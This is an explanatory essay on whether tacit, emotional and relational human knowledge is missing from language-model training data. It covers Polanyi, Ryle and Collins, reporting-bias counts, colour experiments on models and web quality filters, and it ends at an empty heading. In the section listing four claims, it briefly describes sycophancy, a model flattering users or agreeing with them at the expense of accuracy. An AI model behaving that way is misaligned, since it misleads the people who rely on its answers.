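# Tacit, emotional and relational human knowledge in the training data of language models

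## The kinds of knowledge in question and how a model learns from text

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from existing text. Its developers gather a corpus, a very large body of documents that comes mostly from the web, and train the program to predict how each document continues. The chatbots ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models. Anything people write down can in principle end up in the corpus, but people seldom write down everything they know. They probably leave out the most about practical skills, feelings and how to deal with other people. This raises the worry that the models lack something that good judgement requires.

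On a surgical ward, a patient who goes to theatre at eight tells his nurse that he is fine. She notices that he has folded the same blanket twice and that he answers a little too fast, and she concludes that he is frightened. She could truthfully tell him that the operation is routine, which another patient might like to hear. Instead she sits down and asks who is fetching him on Friday, and he starts to talk. A textbook could hold some of what she used, for instance that many patients fear the anaesthetic. She could put some of it in his notes if asked, such as that he relaxes when people mention his daughter. But she may be unable to say what in his voice gave him away, and a written account of how long she waited before speaking would not teach a student nurse how long to wait.

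### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but has not put into words, or cannot. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he starts from "the fact that we can know more than we can tell". Its opposite is explicit knowledge, which someone has put into words, numbers or diagrams.

*Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) explains why people struggle to tell what they know by distinguishing attending to a thing from relying on it. People can report what they attend to, but they are vague or ignorant about what they merely rely on. A batsman attends to the ball and relies on his awareness of the bat; if he looks at the bat, he misses. A cyclist attends to the ride and relies on a pattern of small muscular acts. He may not know what those acts are, or may be quite mistaken about them, and still stay upright.

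Reading faces has the same structure. Polanyi observes that people recognise a mood in a face but can name the signs of it only very roughly. The British police of his day built likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 facial features, but used the composite only as one clue among several. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised him only from a film of him walking. In a laboratory experiment from around 1950, psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon anticipated the shock at the right moments, yet picked out the wrong syllables when the experimenters questioned them.

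Tacit knowledge can sometimes be put into words later. A study of a swimmer's movements may identify some of the acts that keep him afloat, and this can help in training. Polanyi argues that such instructions succeed only because the pupil discovers, by his own intelligent effort, something the teacher did not manage to tell him. A medical student can read lists of symptoms in a textbook, for example, but still has to learn at the bedside how to apply them. This matters a good deal for a program that learns from text. A nursing manual is written for a reader who already has a body, a childhood and some weeks on a ward, and the corpus contains the manual without that experience.

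Gilbert Ryle, a British philosopher, drew a related distinction in the 1940s between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out his arguments and the replies. One argument is that if every intelligent act required first considering a proposition, the result would be a regress. Considering a proposition can itself be done well or badly, so it would require another such act first, and nobody could ever begin. Another argument is that telling a poor player a set of truths, whatever they are, does not make him a good one. Ryle also held that people acquire the two kinds of knowledge at different speeds: "Truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated".

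Some philosophers, whom Ryle called intellectualists, think that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On a simple version of their view, to know how to swim is to know of some way of swimming that it is a way to swim. Critics object that a beginner can know this fact, because an instructor has pointed at a swimmer and truly said "you could swim like that", and may still be unable to swim. Intellectualists answer that the beginner does not yet grasp the fact in a practical manner, and critics reply that this practical grasp is just ability under another name. The dispute need not be settled here, since even the intellectualists' answer concedes that hearing the sentence is not enough to know how to swim.

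### Collins's three kinds

Polanyi's examples mix several reasons why knowledge is hard to write down. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science at Cardiff University, separated them in his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. He restates the division in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* in response to two reviewers.

Relational tacit knowledge, in Collins's terms, is tacit "for no deep reason". The person who has it is keeping it secret, or does not realize that anyone else needs to hear it. His first published study, in 1974, followed scientists who were learning to build a new type of laser, and much of what the successful builders knew was of this kind. The nurse's knowledge about the patient's daughter is another example. The name is unfortunate because the category has no special connection with love, friendship or care, and *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge* (2015) proposes a replacement.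 The phrase "relational knowledge" is better kept for knowledge about people and relationships.

Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body. Balancing on a bicycle is the standard example, used by Polanyi and in the University of Chicago Press description of Collins's book. For Collins, such knowledge is hard to make explicit because of the limits of human bodies and brains, which science could in principle overcome. He counts building a machine that does the job as one way of making knowledge explicit, and the Université de Lorraine's *Appel à contributions/ Call for Papers* on the book notes that robots already ride bicycles.

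Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and individuals draw on it by living in that community. In a passage reproduced on the blog Knowledge Problem (2010), Collins gives language as the main example, because no individual decides what counts as current English. He adds that a cyclist needs somatic knowledge to stay upright but collective knowledge to ride in traffic, where conventions differ from place to place. Similarly, he argues that machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. He sees no way to build on present knowledge to make collective tacit knowledge explicit, though he allows that some future genius might find one.

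Not everyone accepts that a group can hold knowledge. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* argues that Collins repeats an old confusion between what logic requires people to presuppose and what groups of people in fact share, and it offers a social account of understanding that does not rely on the collective. If that is right, the strongest of Collins's barriers may be less unified than he supposes.

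Medicine offers a rough test of the scheme. Stephen Henry, a primary care physician who reviewed the book for the Polanyi Society's journal, had video-recorded routine visits to the doctor and then interviewed doctors and patients while they watched the recordings. Most of their comments were about things they had not noticed at the time, which is relational tacit knowledge in Collins's sense. A few doctors mentioned adjusting their tone of voice, which patients rarely remarked on. One patient was satisfied because her doctor was much kinder than the last one, a judgement that depends on a shared sense of what counts as kindness in a doctor. It is encouraging that people could say so much once someone asked, but an interview can only collect what people manage to say, so the method was bound to favour the knowledge that is easiest to put into words.

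The philosopher Charles Lowney, writing in the same issue, objects that Collins draws too hard a line between what people can make explicit and what they cannot. He adds a middle category of knowledge that people can convey indirectly, or can keep spelling out without ever finishing. Much writing about grief or marriage seems to convey knowledge of this kind. Novelists have put some of it into words, though no one thinks they have captured all of it.

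### Feelings, relationships and intuition

Emotional knowledge is the ability to recognise, understand and respond well to feelings, both one's own and other people's. The psychologists John Mayer and Peter Salovey, in *What Is Emotional Intelligence?* (1997), divide it into four abilities: perceiving emotion, using emotion to help thinking, understanding emotion, and managing it. The nurse perceives fear in the patient's voice. Her unease makes her look at him again before moving on. She understands that fear can come out as irritation and that talking may ease it, and she manages both his fear and her impatience with a late start. The definition covers what a person can do well or badly, so it leaves open whether something without feelings could have emotional knowledge.

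Text probably conveys some of the four abilities better than others. Facts about how emotions arise and change are fairly easy to put into words, and psychology books contain many of them. Perceiving emotions depends on the signs that Polanyi's observers could not name. For example, a transcript of the conversation on the ward would not show how quickly the patient answered the nurse's question.

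Relational knowledge consists of knowledge of a particular person and knowledge of how to treat someone within a relationship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists acquaintance, the way people know their mothers and friends, as a kind of knowledge alongside knowing that and knowing how. Knowledge of a person is hard to pass on in writing. Polanyi remarks that any description people can give of someone will usually fit millions of others, even though they could tell him apart from all of them at a glance. Knowledge of how to treat someone includes what a nurse may say to a patient but not to a colleague, or how much teasing a friend will accept. Professional codes state some of these norms, but families and friends mostly do not state theirs, many of which last only as long as the relationship does.

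Intuition, a fast judgement whose grounds a person cannot fully state, can draw on any of these kinds of knowledge. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied experts at work, argue in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that such judgements deserve trust only when two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have learned those cues through long practice with feedback. The nurse's reading of fear meets these conditions fairly well, since frightened patients resemble one another and she learns within minutes whether her approach has worked. Her hunch about how the man will be coping in a year meets them poorly, because he goes home and she never hears how he is. She may feel equally certain of both, but Kahneman and Klein warn against taking confidence as evidence of accuracy. The absence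 of an unwritten hunch from a corpus is therefore not always a loss, since some of what people feel sure of and cannot justify is prejudice.

These kinds of knowledge overlap in the nurse, but they can also occur separately. Knowing how to ride a bicycle is tacit and has little to do with emotion. Knowing that frightened people tend to ask the same question twice is emotional knowledge, but it is explicit. A note on a hospital chart saying that the patient hates his first name is relational knowledge in writing. A chess master's sense of a strong move is an intuition that doesn't involve anyone's feelings. A model might therefore do well on one kind and badly on another, so a test of one is weak evidence about the rest.

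### How a language model learns from text

In *the difference between human and artificial intelligence*, Peter Levine, who is staying in Cornwall, considers the ten sights ChatGPT recommends to visitors there, including St Ives, Land's End and St Michael's Mount. He supposes that the name St Ives often appears in texts near words such as "charming" and "cobbled streets", and that the program builds its sentence about the town from such patterns. He adds that people do something a little like this when they pass on what they have heard or read.

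Developers of language models collect far more web text than they use, then remove duplicates and spam. Many also apply a quality filter, a program that scores documents and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The remaining text is used for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Software splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every position in a document, the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. This is about 0.69 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities, to lower the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous number of tokens.

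This procedure does not require anyone to have stated a rule. Suppose a story reads "He said he was fine, but his hands were". A model lowers its penalty by giving "shaking" a high probability, and it can learn the connection between fear, denial and hands from thousands of scenes in which no writer explains it. Grammar is the clearest precedent. Most people cannot state the rules of their own language, yet their sentences follow those rules, and models that learn from the sentences write grammatically. A model trained this way can therefore learn knowledge that people never state, but only if that knowledge leaves a trace in what they write.

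Collins's leading example of collective knowledge, which he thought the hardest kind to make explicit, was language, yet language is what these models handle best. A corpus can describe balance but not supply it, though an engineer can build it into a robot. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2025) acknowledges the startling improvement in the handling of language but argues that learning from the internet is no substitute for growing up in a society. He also argues that ChatGPT has no moral compass, since it offers fabrications as fluently as facts. The fluent fabrication is easy to observe, but Collins's claim that a missing upbringing explains it is a theory. A rival explanation is the way developers train and reward the models. A follow-up paper, *More problems of large language models*, sorts the failures into thirteen kinds and again attributes them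 mainly to where the models get their information.

A pretrained model continues documents, and post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train the model on examples of good replies, ask people to compare two replies and train it towards the kind they prefer, or reward it for results that a program can check. Much post-training is fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Comparisons give the model a second way to learn tacit knowledge. A rater who finds one reply kinder than another can choose it without being able to say why, and the choice still shifts the model. What the model learns this way depends on who the raters are and how long they spend looking at the replies.

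### The worry as four claims

The worry about unwritten knowledge is really a chain of four claims:

1. People leave much of their tacit, emotional and relational knowledge out of what they write.
2. The selection of training data removes more of it.
3. Models therefore lack it.
4. The lack distorts their values and judgement.

Each of these claims can be true or false independently. The claim about omission concerns human habits, and one of its sources is reporting bias, the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. The written record changes as those habits change. *Large language models and scientific discourse* (2026) argues that models have improved because people have written more for them to draw on or have added corrections by hand, not because the models reason any better. The paper describes a new version of the Monty Hall problem, a probability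 puzzle about a prize behind one of three doors, which a panel of models and a panel of people answered very differently. It predicts that further writing or manual corrections will soon remove the difference. One puzzle cannot separate the effects of better text from those of better reasoning, but the prediction does show how an omission might disappear once enough people write about the missing subject. The paper also describes "overshadowing", in which an established body of writing is so dominant that models keep giving the old answer even after a small change to the question has made it nonsense. Something similar could happen with comfort if the standard consoling phrase were so common in the corpus that models used it instead of a rarer reply that suits the person.

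The claim about selection could be true even if people write a great deal about their feelings. Strangers console one another at length in online forums, for example, but a filter that selects for encyclopedic prose might discard all of those threads, or it might discard most and still leave enough for a model to learn from.

The conclusion that models lack the knowledge does not follow from the two claims before it, despite the "therefore". Traces in the remaining text may be enough for a model to learn from, as they were for grammar, and post-training may supply what pretraining missed. A weakness in a model would not prove that its corpus was at fault either. The model may have learned the relevant pattern but fail to use it, or a user asking for advice about a friend may have left out the one fact that any adviser would need. Only tests of the models themselves can show whether they lack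 the knowledge.

The claim about values and judgement needs its own evidence, because a gap in knowledge may be harmless. Some good decisions rest on principles that people have written down many times, and where Kahneman and Klein's conditions fail, lacking an intuition may even be an advantage. Bad judgement can also have other causes, such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. A model that recognised exactly what its users hoped to hear, and told them that, would have plenty of emotional knowledge but poor judgement, and adding more text about feelings to its corpus might not help.

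## What people leave out of writing

People mostly write about what seems worth telling. Someone who gets to work an hour late may apologise by email and complain about the trains online, but would have little reason to write about arriving on time. This causes reporting bias, which is the easiest to measure of all the reasons a corpus might misrepresent ordinary life.

### Counting what people mention

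Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), looked up how often various words and phrases occurred in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" occurred 2,843,529 times, "hugged" 610,040 times and "blinked" 390,692 times, although people blink thousands of times a day and very few ever murder anyone. "Was late" was about fifteen times as common as "was on time".

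Gordon and Van Durme's figures for breathing are useful because the true ratio is known. People breathe out as often as they breathe in, yet "inhaled" occurred 984,613 times and "exhaled" only 168,985 times. Some of this difference probably comes from phrases like "inhaled steroids", which don't describe someone taking a breath. Word counts also include murders that happen only in novels, and they count a real murder again for every newspaper that covers it. Gordon and Van Durme also used Knext, a program that extracts general claims about the world from text. It picked up blinking more often than murder (21,973 times against 16,890), and lateness 31,168 times against 14 for punctuality. The size of the bias therefore depends a good deal on how one counts, but neither method comes close to the real ratio of blinks to murders.

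The arithmetic is simple. If an event happens *N* times and people write about a share *r* of those occurrences, the expected number of mentions *M* is

*M* = *N* × *r*

Suppose the couples in a small town have 1,000 small reconciliations and 10 break-ups in a year. They write about 0.1% of the reconciliations and 20% of the break-ups, which gives 1 mention of a reconciliation and 2 of break-ups. Reconciliations outnumber break-ups by 100 to 1 in the town, but break-ups outnumber reconciliations by 2 to 1 in the written record. The ratio in the record is off by a factor of 200, which is the ratio of the two reporting rates. Anyone who knew the rates could divide the mentions by them to recover the true counts. But the rates can't be worked out from the mentions alone, because the same record could come from a town with one reconciliation and two break-ups where people wrote about everything.

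More text of the same kind does not correct the proportions. A million such towns would produce a million accounts of reconciliations and two million of break-ups. But a million accounts would be plenty for learning how couples make up. Reporting bias is therefore a bigger problem for estimating how common something is than for finding examples of it. The examples may still be unrepresentative, since people are more likely to write about a reconciliation that involved a long letter than one where someone brought their annoyed partner a cup of tea.

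### The colour experiments

Reconciliations are hard to count, so the effect of reporting bias is easier to test on simpler facts. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) tests it on the colours of everyday objects. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana", presumably because writers see no need to mention that a banana is yellow. A model that learned only from these word pairs would predict that bananas are usually green.

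The researchers asked crowdworkers to rate how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of eleven basic colours. Every batch included spinach as a check, and the researchers rejected the batch if the worker did not rate spinach as mostly green. They then sorted the objects into 198 with a single typical colour (such as carrots), 208 with a few (such as apples) and 115 that could be almost any colour (such as shirts). In the digitised books, writers stated the colour less often when it was obvious, putting a colour word in front of the single-colour objects in 5.6% of mentions, against 20.3% for the objects that could be almost any colour.

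Paik and colleagues then asked fourteen text-only models to complete sentences such as "Most bananas are" with a colour. On the single-colour objects, where the bias should matter most, even the best model did no better than picking the colour word that most often came before the object in the books. The models' answers were also closer to the colours in text than to the colours people reported.

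These were small models, with at most 1.5 billion weights. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test on models with up to 540 billion weights and got different results. The percentages below are the shares of objects for which each method picked the most typical colour.

| Method | All 521 objects | 198 single-colour objects |
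|---|---|---|
| Word counts in Google's books | 36.3% | 43.9% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion weights | 36.1% | 40.4% |
| RoBERTa Large, 335 million weights | 37.6% | 42.9% |
| PaLM, 8 billion weights | 43.8% | 53.0% |
| PaLM, 540 billion weights | 64.9% | 80.8% |
| GPT-3, largest version | 63.1% | 82.3% |

The comparison is not quite equal, because the PaLM and GPT-3 figures come from prompts that began with five worked examples, while those for the two small models come from the best of ten phrasings for each object. Liu and colleagues found that the small models could drop to chance level when tested the same way as the large ones, so larger models probably do perform better. Size also changed what the answers resembled. The smaller PaLM's rankings of colours correlated more closely with the word counts (0.62) than with people's ratings (0.53), whereas the largest PaLM's correlated more closely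 with people's ratings (0.66 against 0.60).

Without the worked examples, the largest PaLM did much worse, getting only 53.0% of the single-colour objects right. Five examples can hardly have taught it the colours of the other objects, so presumably it had already learned most of them and the examples helped it produce them.

Liu and colleagues suggest two ways a model could learn from text what people rarely write. Longer passages may give an object's typical colour where counts of neighbouring words miss it. The models may also have learned what "most" implies, so that a question about most bananas makes them less likely to answer with the colour of an unusual banana that someone thought worth describing. The researchers could not check either explanation against the models' training text, and they warn against generalising from colour to visual reasoning in general. Models have grown since,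 and many now learn from images too. Paik and colleagues found that learning from images reduces the effect of the bias but does not remove it.

### From colours to feelings

The colour experiments refute a strong version of the worry, that a model trained on text must reproduce the proportions it finds there. They are much less reassuring about feelings and relationships. Nearly everyone agrees on the colour of a banana, it doesn't vary between households, and one plain sentence can state it. No such sentence can state how often couples who quarrel over money make up by bedtime, because the answer depends on the couple, and the two partners may not even agree afterwards that they quarrelled.

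Sentences about who does what to whom provide somewhat closer evidence. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) used 1,215 pairs of sentences to test whether five pretrained models gave the more plausible event a higher probability. The models almost always preferred sentences like "The teacher bought the laptop" to "The laptop bought the teacher". They were less consistent, though still better than chance, with pairs like "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny".

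Reporting bias would help explain this. Hardly anyone writes about laptops buying teachers, but people do write about unlikely events, often because they are unlikely. Another possible explanation is that a model can reject the laptop sentence by learning that laptops do not buy things, whereas the nanny and the boy can both teach. The five models were also far smaller than the largest PaLM, so the gap may have narrowed as the colour gap did. Still, judgement about people depends mostly on knowing what is likely. To advise someone whose friend has not replied for three days, an adviser needs to know how often such a silence means the friend is angry rather than busy.

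A proper test for feelings would need an equivalent of the crowdworkers' ratings, which is hard to get. Anyone can rate bananas from experience, but someone rating how often other couples make up has to rely on the few couples they know and on what they have read, which already contains the bias. It would be better to message volunteers at random times of day, ask what they are feeling, and compare their answers with what they post online. This would measure *r* for each emotion.

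How often people write about a feeling probably depends on the website. They may post about a holiday under their own names and about despair under a pseudonym, and seldom mention mild boredom or envy anywhere. If so, a corpus drawn from social media profiles would make life look happier than it is, and one drawn from advice forums would make it look worse. Mixing the two would not necessarily give an accurate picture, because ordinary contentment might be rare in both.

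### Knowledge that stays off the page

Reporting bias covers what people could easily have described but did not think worth mentioning. Other knowledge is missing from writing because people share it only in private. For example, a family may decide in the car how to tell a grandmother about a diagnosis, and never write any of it down. What people say in private also differs from what they publish. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2022) observes that informal talk between scientists may rightly dwell more on untested hunches than a journal article does. Published articles are therefore not a fair sample of what scientists think, and published advice is probably not a fair sample of what friends tell each other.

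People can pass on practical knowledge in private talk without fully understanding it. Harry Collins and the computer scientist Simon Thorne give an example in *Large language models and scientific discourse*, drawn from the laser builders Collins studied in the 1970s. The laser needed a capacitor about the size of a car battery. Scientists who worked from the circuit diagram naturally put it on the bench, and their lasers failed. Those who had spent time with a successful group tended to copy its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the top electrode. This kept the connecting lead short, which reduced its inductance, a property that resists rapid changes in current. Builders could copy the arrangement without knowing why it worked, and the explanation spread only later.

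In that case the missing knowledge was eventually written down. Collins and Thorne think this is normal in science, although scientists keep developing new unwritten knowledge as they try new things. Families have less reason to write up what works. A father whose son will talk about school only while they are washing the car has nowhere to publish this, and he may never notice it himself.

Writing leaves out bodily skills, such as a cyclist's balance, because a description cannot convey them. Other knowledge is missing because the people who have it write very little. A home carer with thirty years' experience of calming people with dementia may never have posted anything about it. Her work may still appear in the corpus through accounts by inspectors, researchers and her clients' relatives, but these record what the writers noticed and cared about. Similarly, almost everything written about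 young children's feelings is written by adults.

Many communities pass on history, law and advice about marriage through speech, song or ceremony. A visitor who writes down a story preserves its words but may leave out who has the right to tell it, to whom and at what time of year. The community may regard these rules as part of the story's meaning. Some communities do not want outsiders to have such material, so its absence from a corpus is not a fault for developers to correct.

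Most transcripts of speech leave out tone and timing, such as how quickly a frightened patient answers. Novelists convey some of this by mentioning a pause, and a model can learn from them, but they describe the pauses that matter to the plot. Recordings preserve the pauses themselves, but a model trained only on text has no access to them.

### Can a model learn what experts only say aloud?

Collins and Thorne argue that private talk matters most where knowledge is new. In a 2014 study, Collins sent several gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor who claimed that the standard kind of detector could not work. One physicist called the paper professionally done, with clear figures and mostly explained equations, but the group recognised it as fringe science and decided not to pursue it. They had never heard of the author, who had accomplished little, or of the journal,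 whose contributors mostly cited one another. The style seemed wrong, and the argument resembled other cranky attacks on relativity. Collins added a reason the physicists had not given, that their training had taught them where to direct their attention.

According to Collins and Thorne, physicists learn what to ignore almost entirely through contact with other experts, mostly in conversation, in small groups closed to language models. The argument rests on Collins's view that intelligence is a property of societies, not individuals.

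But several of the physicists' reasons do leave written traces. Publication records and citation patterns are public, and Collins and Thorne concede that a model might pick up similar criteria by reading. They reply that physicists would not accept statistics in place of judgement, because every new idea starts out with the statistics against it. Physicists sometimes make exceptions. When Joe Weber claimed that his type of detector was vastly more sensitive than anyone had believed, his colleagues considered the idea because they respected him. One physicist in Collins's study volunteered that he knew the risk of missing an unknown Einstein.

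This is a good objection to ranking papers by popularity, but the larger models in the colour experiments did not just repeat the most popular word pair. One could test whether models are worse than physicists at separating cranks from pioneers, for example with old papers whose fate is now known, provided that the outcome was not in the models' training data. Collins and Thorne did not give their models the fringe paper to judge. They did ask 18 models whether vaccines cause autism, and all of them gave the answer that scientists accept. But that question has been settled in print for years, so the result cannot show how well models judge questions that experts are still discussing.

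Collins and Thorne think the technology to let models listen to speech is close, and they imagine placing a model among physicists to learn as Collins did over 45 years. They doubt this would be enough, since Collins never served the general apprenticeship in physics that the physicists he studied had completed before they specialised. They also warn against feeding models speech from everywhere. Expert groups control who takes part in their discussions, and without such limits a model would pick up rumours and conspiracy theories along with the expertise.

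Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can acquire tacit knowledge, but she uses a definition that the philosopher Martin Davies proposed in 1990. By that definition, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule only if something inside it corresponds to the rule and causes the behaviour that fits it. This falls between storing a rule explicitly, as a database stores the sentence "Paris is the capital of France", and merely behaving in a way that happens to fit the rule. For example, the answers of a program that sorts photographs of cats and dogs may fit the rule that cats have pointed ears, but they may fit a rule about the shape of the pupils equally well.

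He sets three conditions. Budding explains them with an imaginary network that completes sentences about landmarks with either "Paris" or "Berlin":

1. Semantic description: the inputs and outputs must stand for something, as sentences about the Eiffel Tower do.
2. Causal systematicity: a common internal mechanism must produce all the answers that depend on the same fact. A network that had memorised each sentence about the Eiffel Tower separately would fail.
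3. Syntactic structure: inputs that depend on the same fact must share an internal feature that engages this mechanism. "Syntactic" here has nothing to do with grammar.

Davies himself thought that ordinary neural networks could not meet the condition of syntactic structure. Such a network represents "coffee" by a pattern of activity that changes with the context, so the patterns for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" need not share any exact feature. Budding replies that an exact match is not needed. Language models represent words as long lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She argues that this similarity is enough to send related inputs through the same mechanism.

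Her reply makes the condition easier to meet, but similar inputs could in principle still go through different mechanisms, so much depends on the experimental evidence for causal systematicity. Budding relies on a 2022 experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues altered weights in a language model to change single facts, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then gave the new answer to differently worded questions as well, while most unrelated answers stayed the same. If the model had memorised each sentence separately, the change should have affected only one of them.

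Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some changes did not carry over to other wordings, and some affected unrelated facts. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that changes elsewhere in the network worked about as well, which casts doubt on whether the method finds where a fact is stored.

*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) describes Collins and Thorne as replying to Budding, but Collins and Thorne do not cite her, and the two sides mean different things by "tacit". Collins calls knowledge tacit when the people who have it have not put it into words, and he asks how anyone else could acquire it. Davies calls knowledge tacit when a system uses it without storing it as a statement that an observer could read off. The location of the Eiffel Tower is explicit knowledge in Collins's sense because guidebooks give it, but a model may hold it tacitly in Davies's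 sense.

Both sides could therefore be right. A model might meet Davies's conditions for every fact in an encyclopedia and still be unable to tell how long to wait before speaking to a frightened patient. Both senses apply to the unstated rules of grammar, and Budding considers the evidence that models represent these rules fairly robust. To extend the result to feelings, researchers would have to find a judgement that people make reliably but have not explained in writing, and show that a model makes it correctly in new cases. They could then use Davies's conditions to check whether the model uses one mechanism throughout or has only memorised similar scenes.

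## What web corpora contain and what quality filters remove

People write a great deal about their feelings and about one another, and much of it reaches the web, but developers discard most web pages before training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually full figures, since the Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its Olmo models along with the models. The team began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Simple rules removed spam, adult sites, very short pages and anything not in English, leaving 38.8 billion. Removing copies left 9.7 billion, of which 3.15 billion went into the training mix. That is about one in eighty of the original documents, though many of the rest were copies of pages that stayed in.

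Simple filtering rules probably remove some personal writing by accident. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules behind several public corpora. C4, an early one, excludes every page that contains a word from a list of "bad words", so a despairing post with one swear word in it could be lost. For their own 15-trillion-token corpus, FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues dropped pages on which hardly any lines end in punctuation, and pages on which at least two thirds of the lines are shorter than 30 characters. These rules catch menus and lists of keywords, but they can also catch a poem or a pasted exchange of text messages. The team kept the rules because models trained without those pages scored better on tests, and did not count what kinds of writing the rules removed.

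### How WebOrganizer sorts the web

To tell what a filter removes from a corpus, we first need to know what the corpus contains. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) built a tool for this called WebOrganizer. It assigns each page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, which describe the page's style, purpose and origin. A research paper about divorce law, for instance, would have the topic Crime & Law and the format Academic Writing. The researchers based the categories on existing web directories, had Meta's Llama 3.1 405B sort sample pages, and revised the definitions where its answers showed that they were unclear.

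Running such a large model over a whole corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers trained a small classifier to imitate it, first on a million pages labelled by a smaller Llama model and then on 80,000 labelled by the large one. They tested the classifier on pages where the large model had put at least 75% probability on one category (86% of pages for topic and 79% for format). It chose the same topic as the large model 93.5% of the time and the same format 91.8% of the time. These figures measure agreement with another model, not with human readers, and agreement on the more ambiguous pages is presumably lower. The researchers then used the classifier to label 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text, from which they had already removed spam and duplicates.

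The topic closest to relational knowledge is Social Life, which covers family, friends, relationships and community. But each page can have only one topic, and the definitions place mental health under Health and a sport played with friends under Sports & Fitness. A widower's blog about learning to cook for one would probably count as Food & Dining. The Social Life share therefore includes only pages that are mainly about relationships, and leaves out what people say about them while writing about something else.

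### Two definitions of quality

Many quality filters compare web pages with a chosen body of good text, and Penedo and colleagues list several. OpenAI filtered the web text for GPT-3 with a classifier trained on Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Other teams have scored pages by their similarity to Wikipedia alone, which would exclude most diaries.

To select FineWeb-Edu from the larger FineWeb corpus, Penedo and colleagues asked Llama 3 70B to rate 460,000 pages for their value in teaching schoolchildren. Under the instructions, a page can earn up to five points, one after another. It gets the first for containing some basic information relevant to education, and the third for being coherent, suitable for teaching and about key ideas in a school curriculum. The fourth and fifth go to pages that resemble a chapter of a good textbook. The researchers specified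 school level so that the model would not favour highly technical pages such as abstracts of research papers. They then trained a small program to predict the ratings, ran it over all of FineWeb and kept every page that scored at least three. This left 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens.

The other filter comes from DCLM, a project that compares ways of selecting training data. It is a simple classifier based on words and pairs of words. Its examples of good text came from a collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4 and from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people answer questions in plain language. The filter therefore favours pages that read like a chatbot's reply or a patient explanation.

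Both definitions affect emotional writing, though neither team set out to remove it. An account of a father's last week in hospital is unlikely to earn the third point for FineWeb-Edu, because no school curriculum covers it. Its score from the DCLM filter would depend on its wording. An article on what to expect when a parent is dying reads more like a chatbot's answer than a diary entry from the same week does.

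### What each filter keeps

Wettig and colleagues applied each filter separately to their 200 billion tokens and kept the highest-scoring pages, up to 30 billion tokens. The table shows the percentage of tokens in some categories before and after filtering. Social Life is a topic and the rest are formats.

| Category | Corpus | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Life | 4.8 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
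| Personal Blog | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Comment Section | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Creative Writing | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| User Review | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Personal About page | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| *The five personal formats together* | *36.1* | *22.3* | *45.4* |
| Knowledge Article | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Academic Writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |

Before filtering, the five formats in which people usually write as themselves or make up stories account for more than a third of the web. Encyclopedic articles and academic writing together account for 6.3%, and much of the rest is product pages, news and lists of links. Two widely used quality filters change the share of personal writing in opposite directions. The FineWeb-Edu filter reduces the five formats to 22.3% and raises encyclopedic and academic writing to 24.9%. The DCLM filter raises the shares of both groups, largely at the expense of product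 pages, news and lists of links.

Shares can hide how much text disappears. Both filters kept 15% of all tokens, so the fraction *k* of a category that survived is

*k* = 0.15 × (share after) / (share before)

By this calculation, FineWeb-Edu kept about 4% of the Social Life text and DCLM about 14%. FineWeb-Edu kept about 63% of the encyclopedic articles. DCLM kept about 43% of the creative writing, compared with 10% for FineWeb-Edu. DCLM, which kept more of the personal writing than FineWeb-Edu did, still discarded about four fifths of it, but it discarded an even larger share of most other types of text.

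Filtering increases the share of some relevant categories outside the table. The FineWeb-Edu filter doubles the share of Nonfiction Writing, which includes memoirs, essays and obituaries, from 6.6% to 13.7%. It also more than doubles Health, which includes mental health, and raises Religion from 4.8% to 8.1%. Some text about grief may therefore survive, but more of it will come from journalists, doctors and clergy, and less from the bereaved. The DCLM filter doubles the share of speech transcripts, from 2.5% to 5.1%, but these are mostly from sources like interviews and podcasts, in which people know that strangers are listening.

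### Format as a stand-in for feeling

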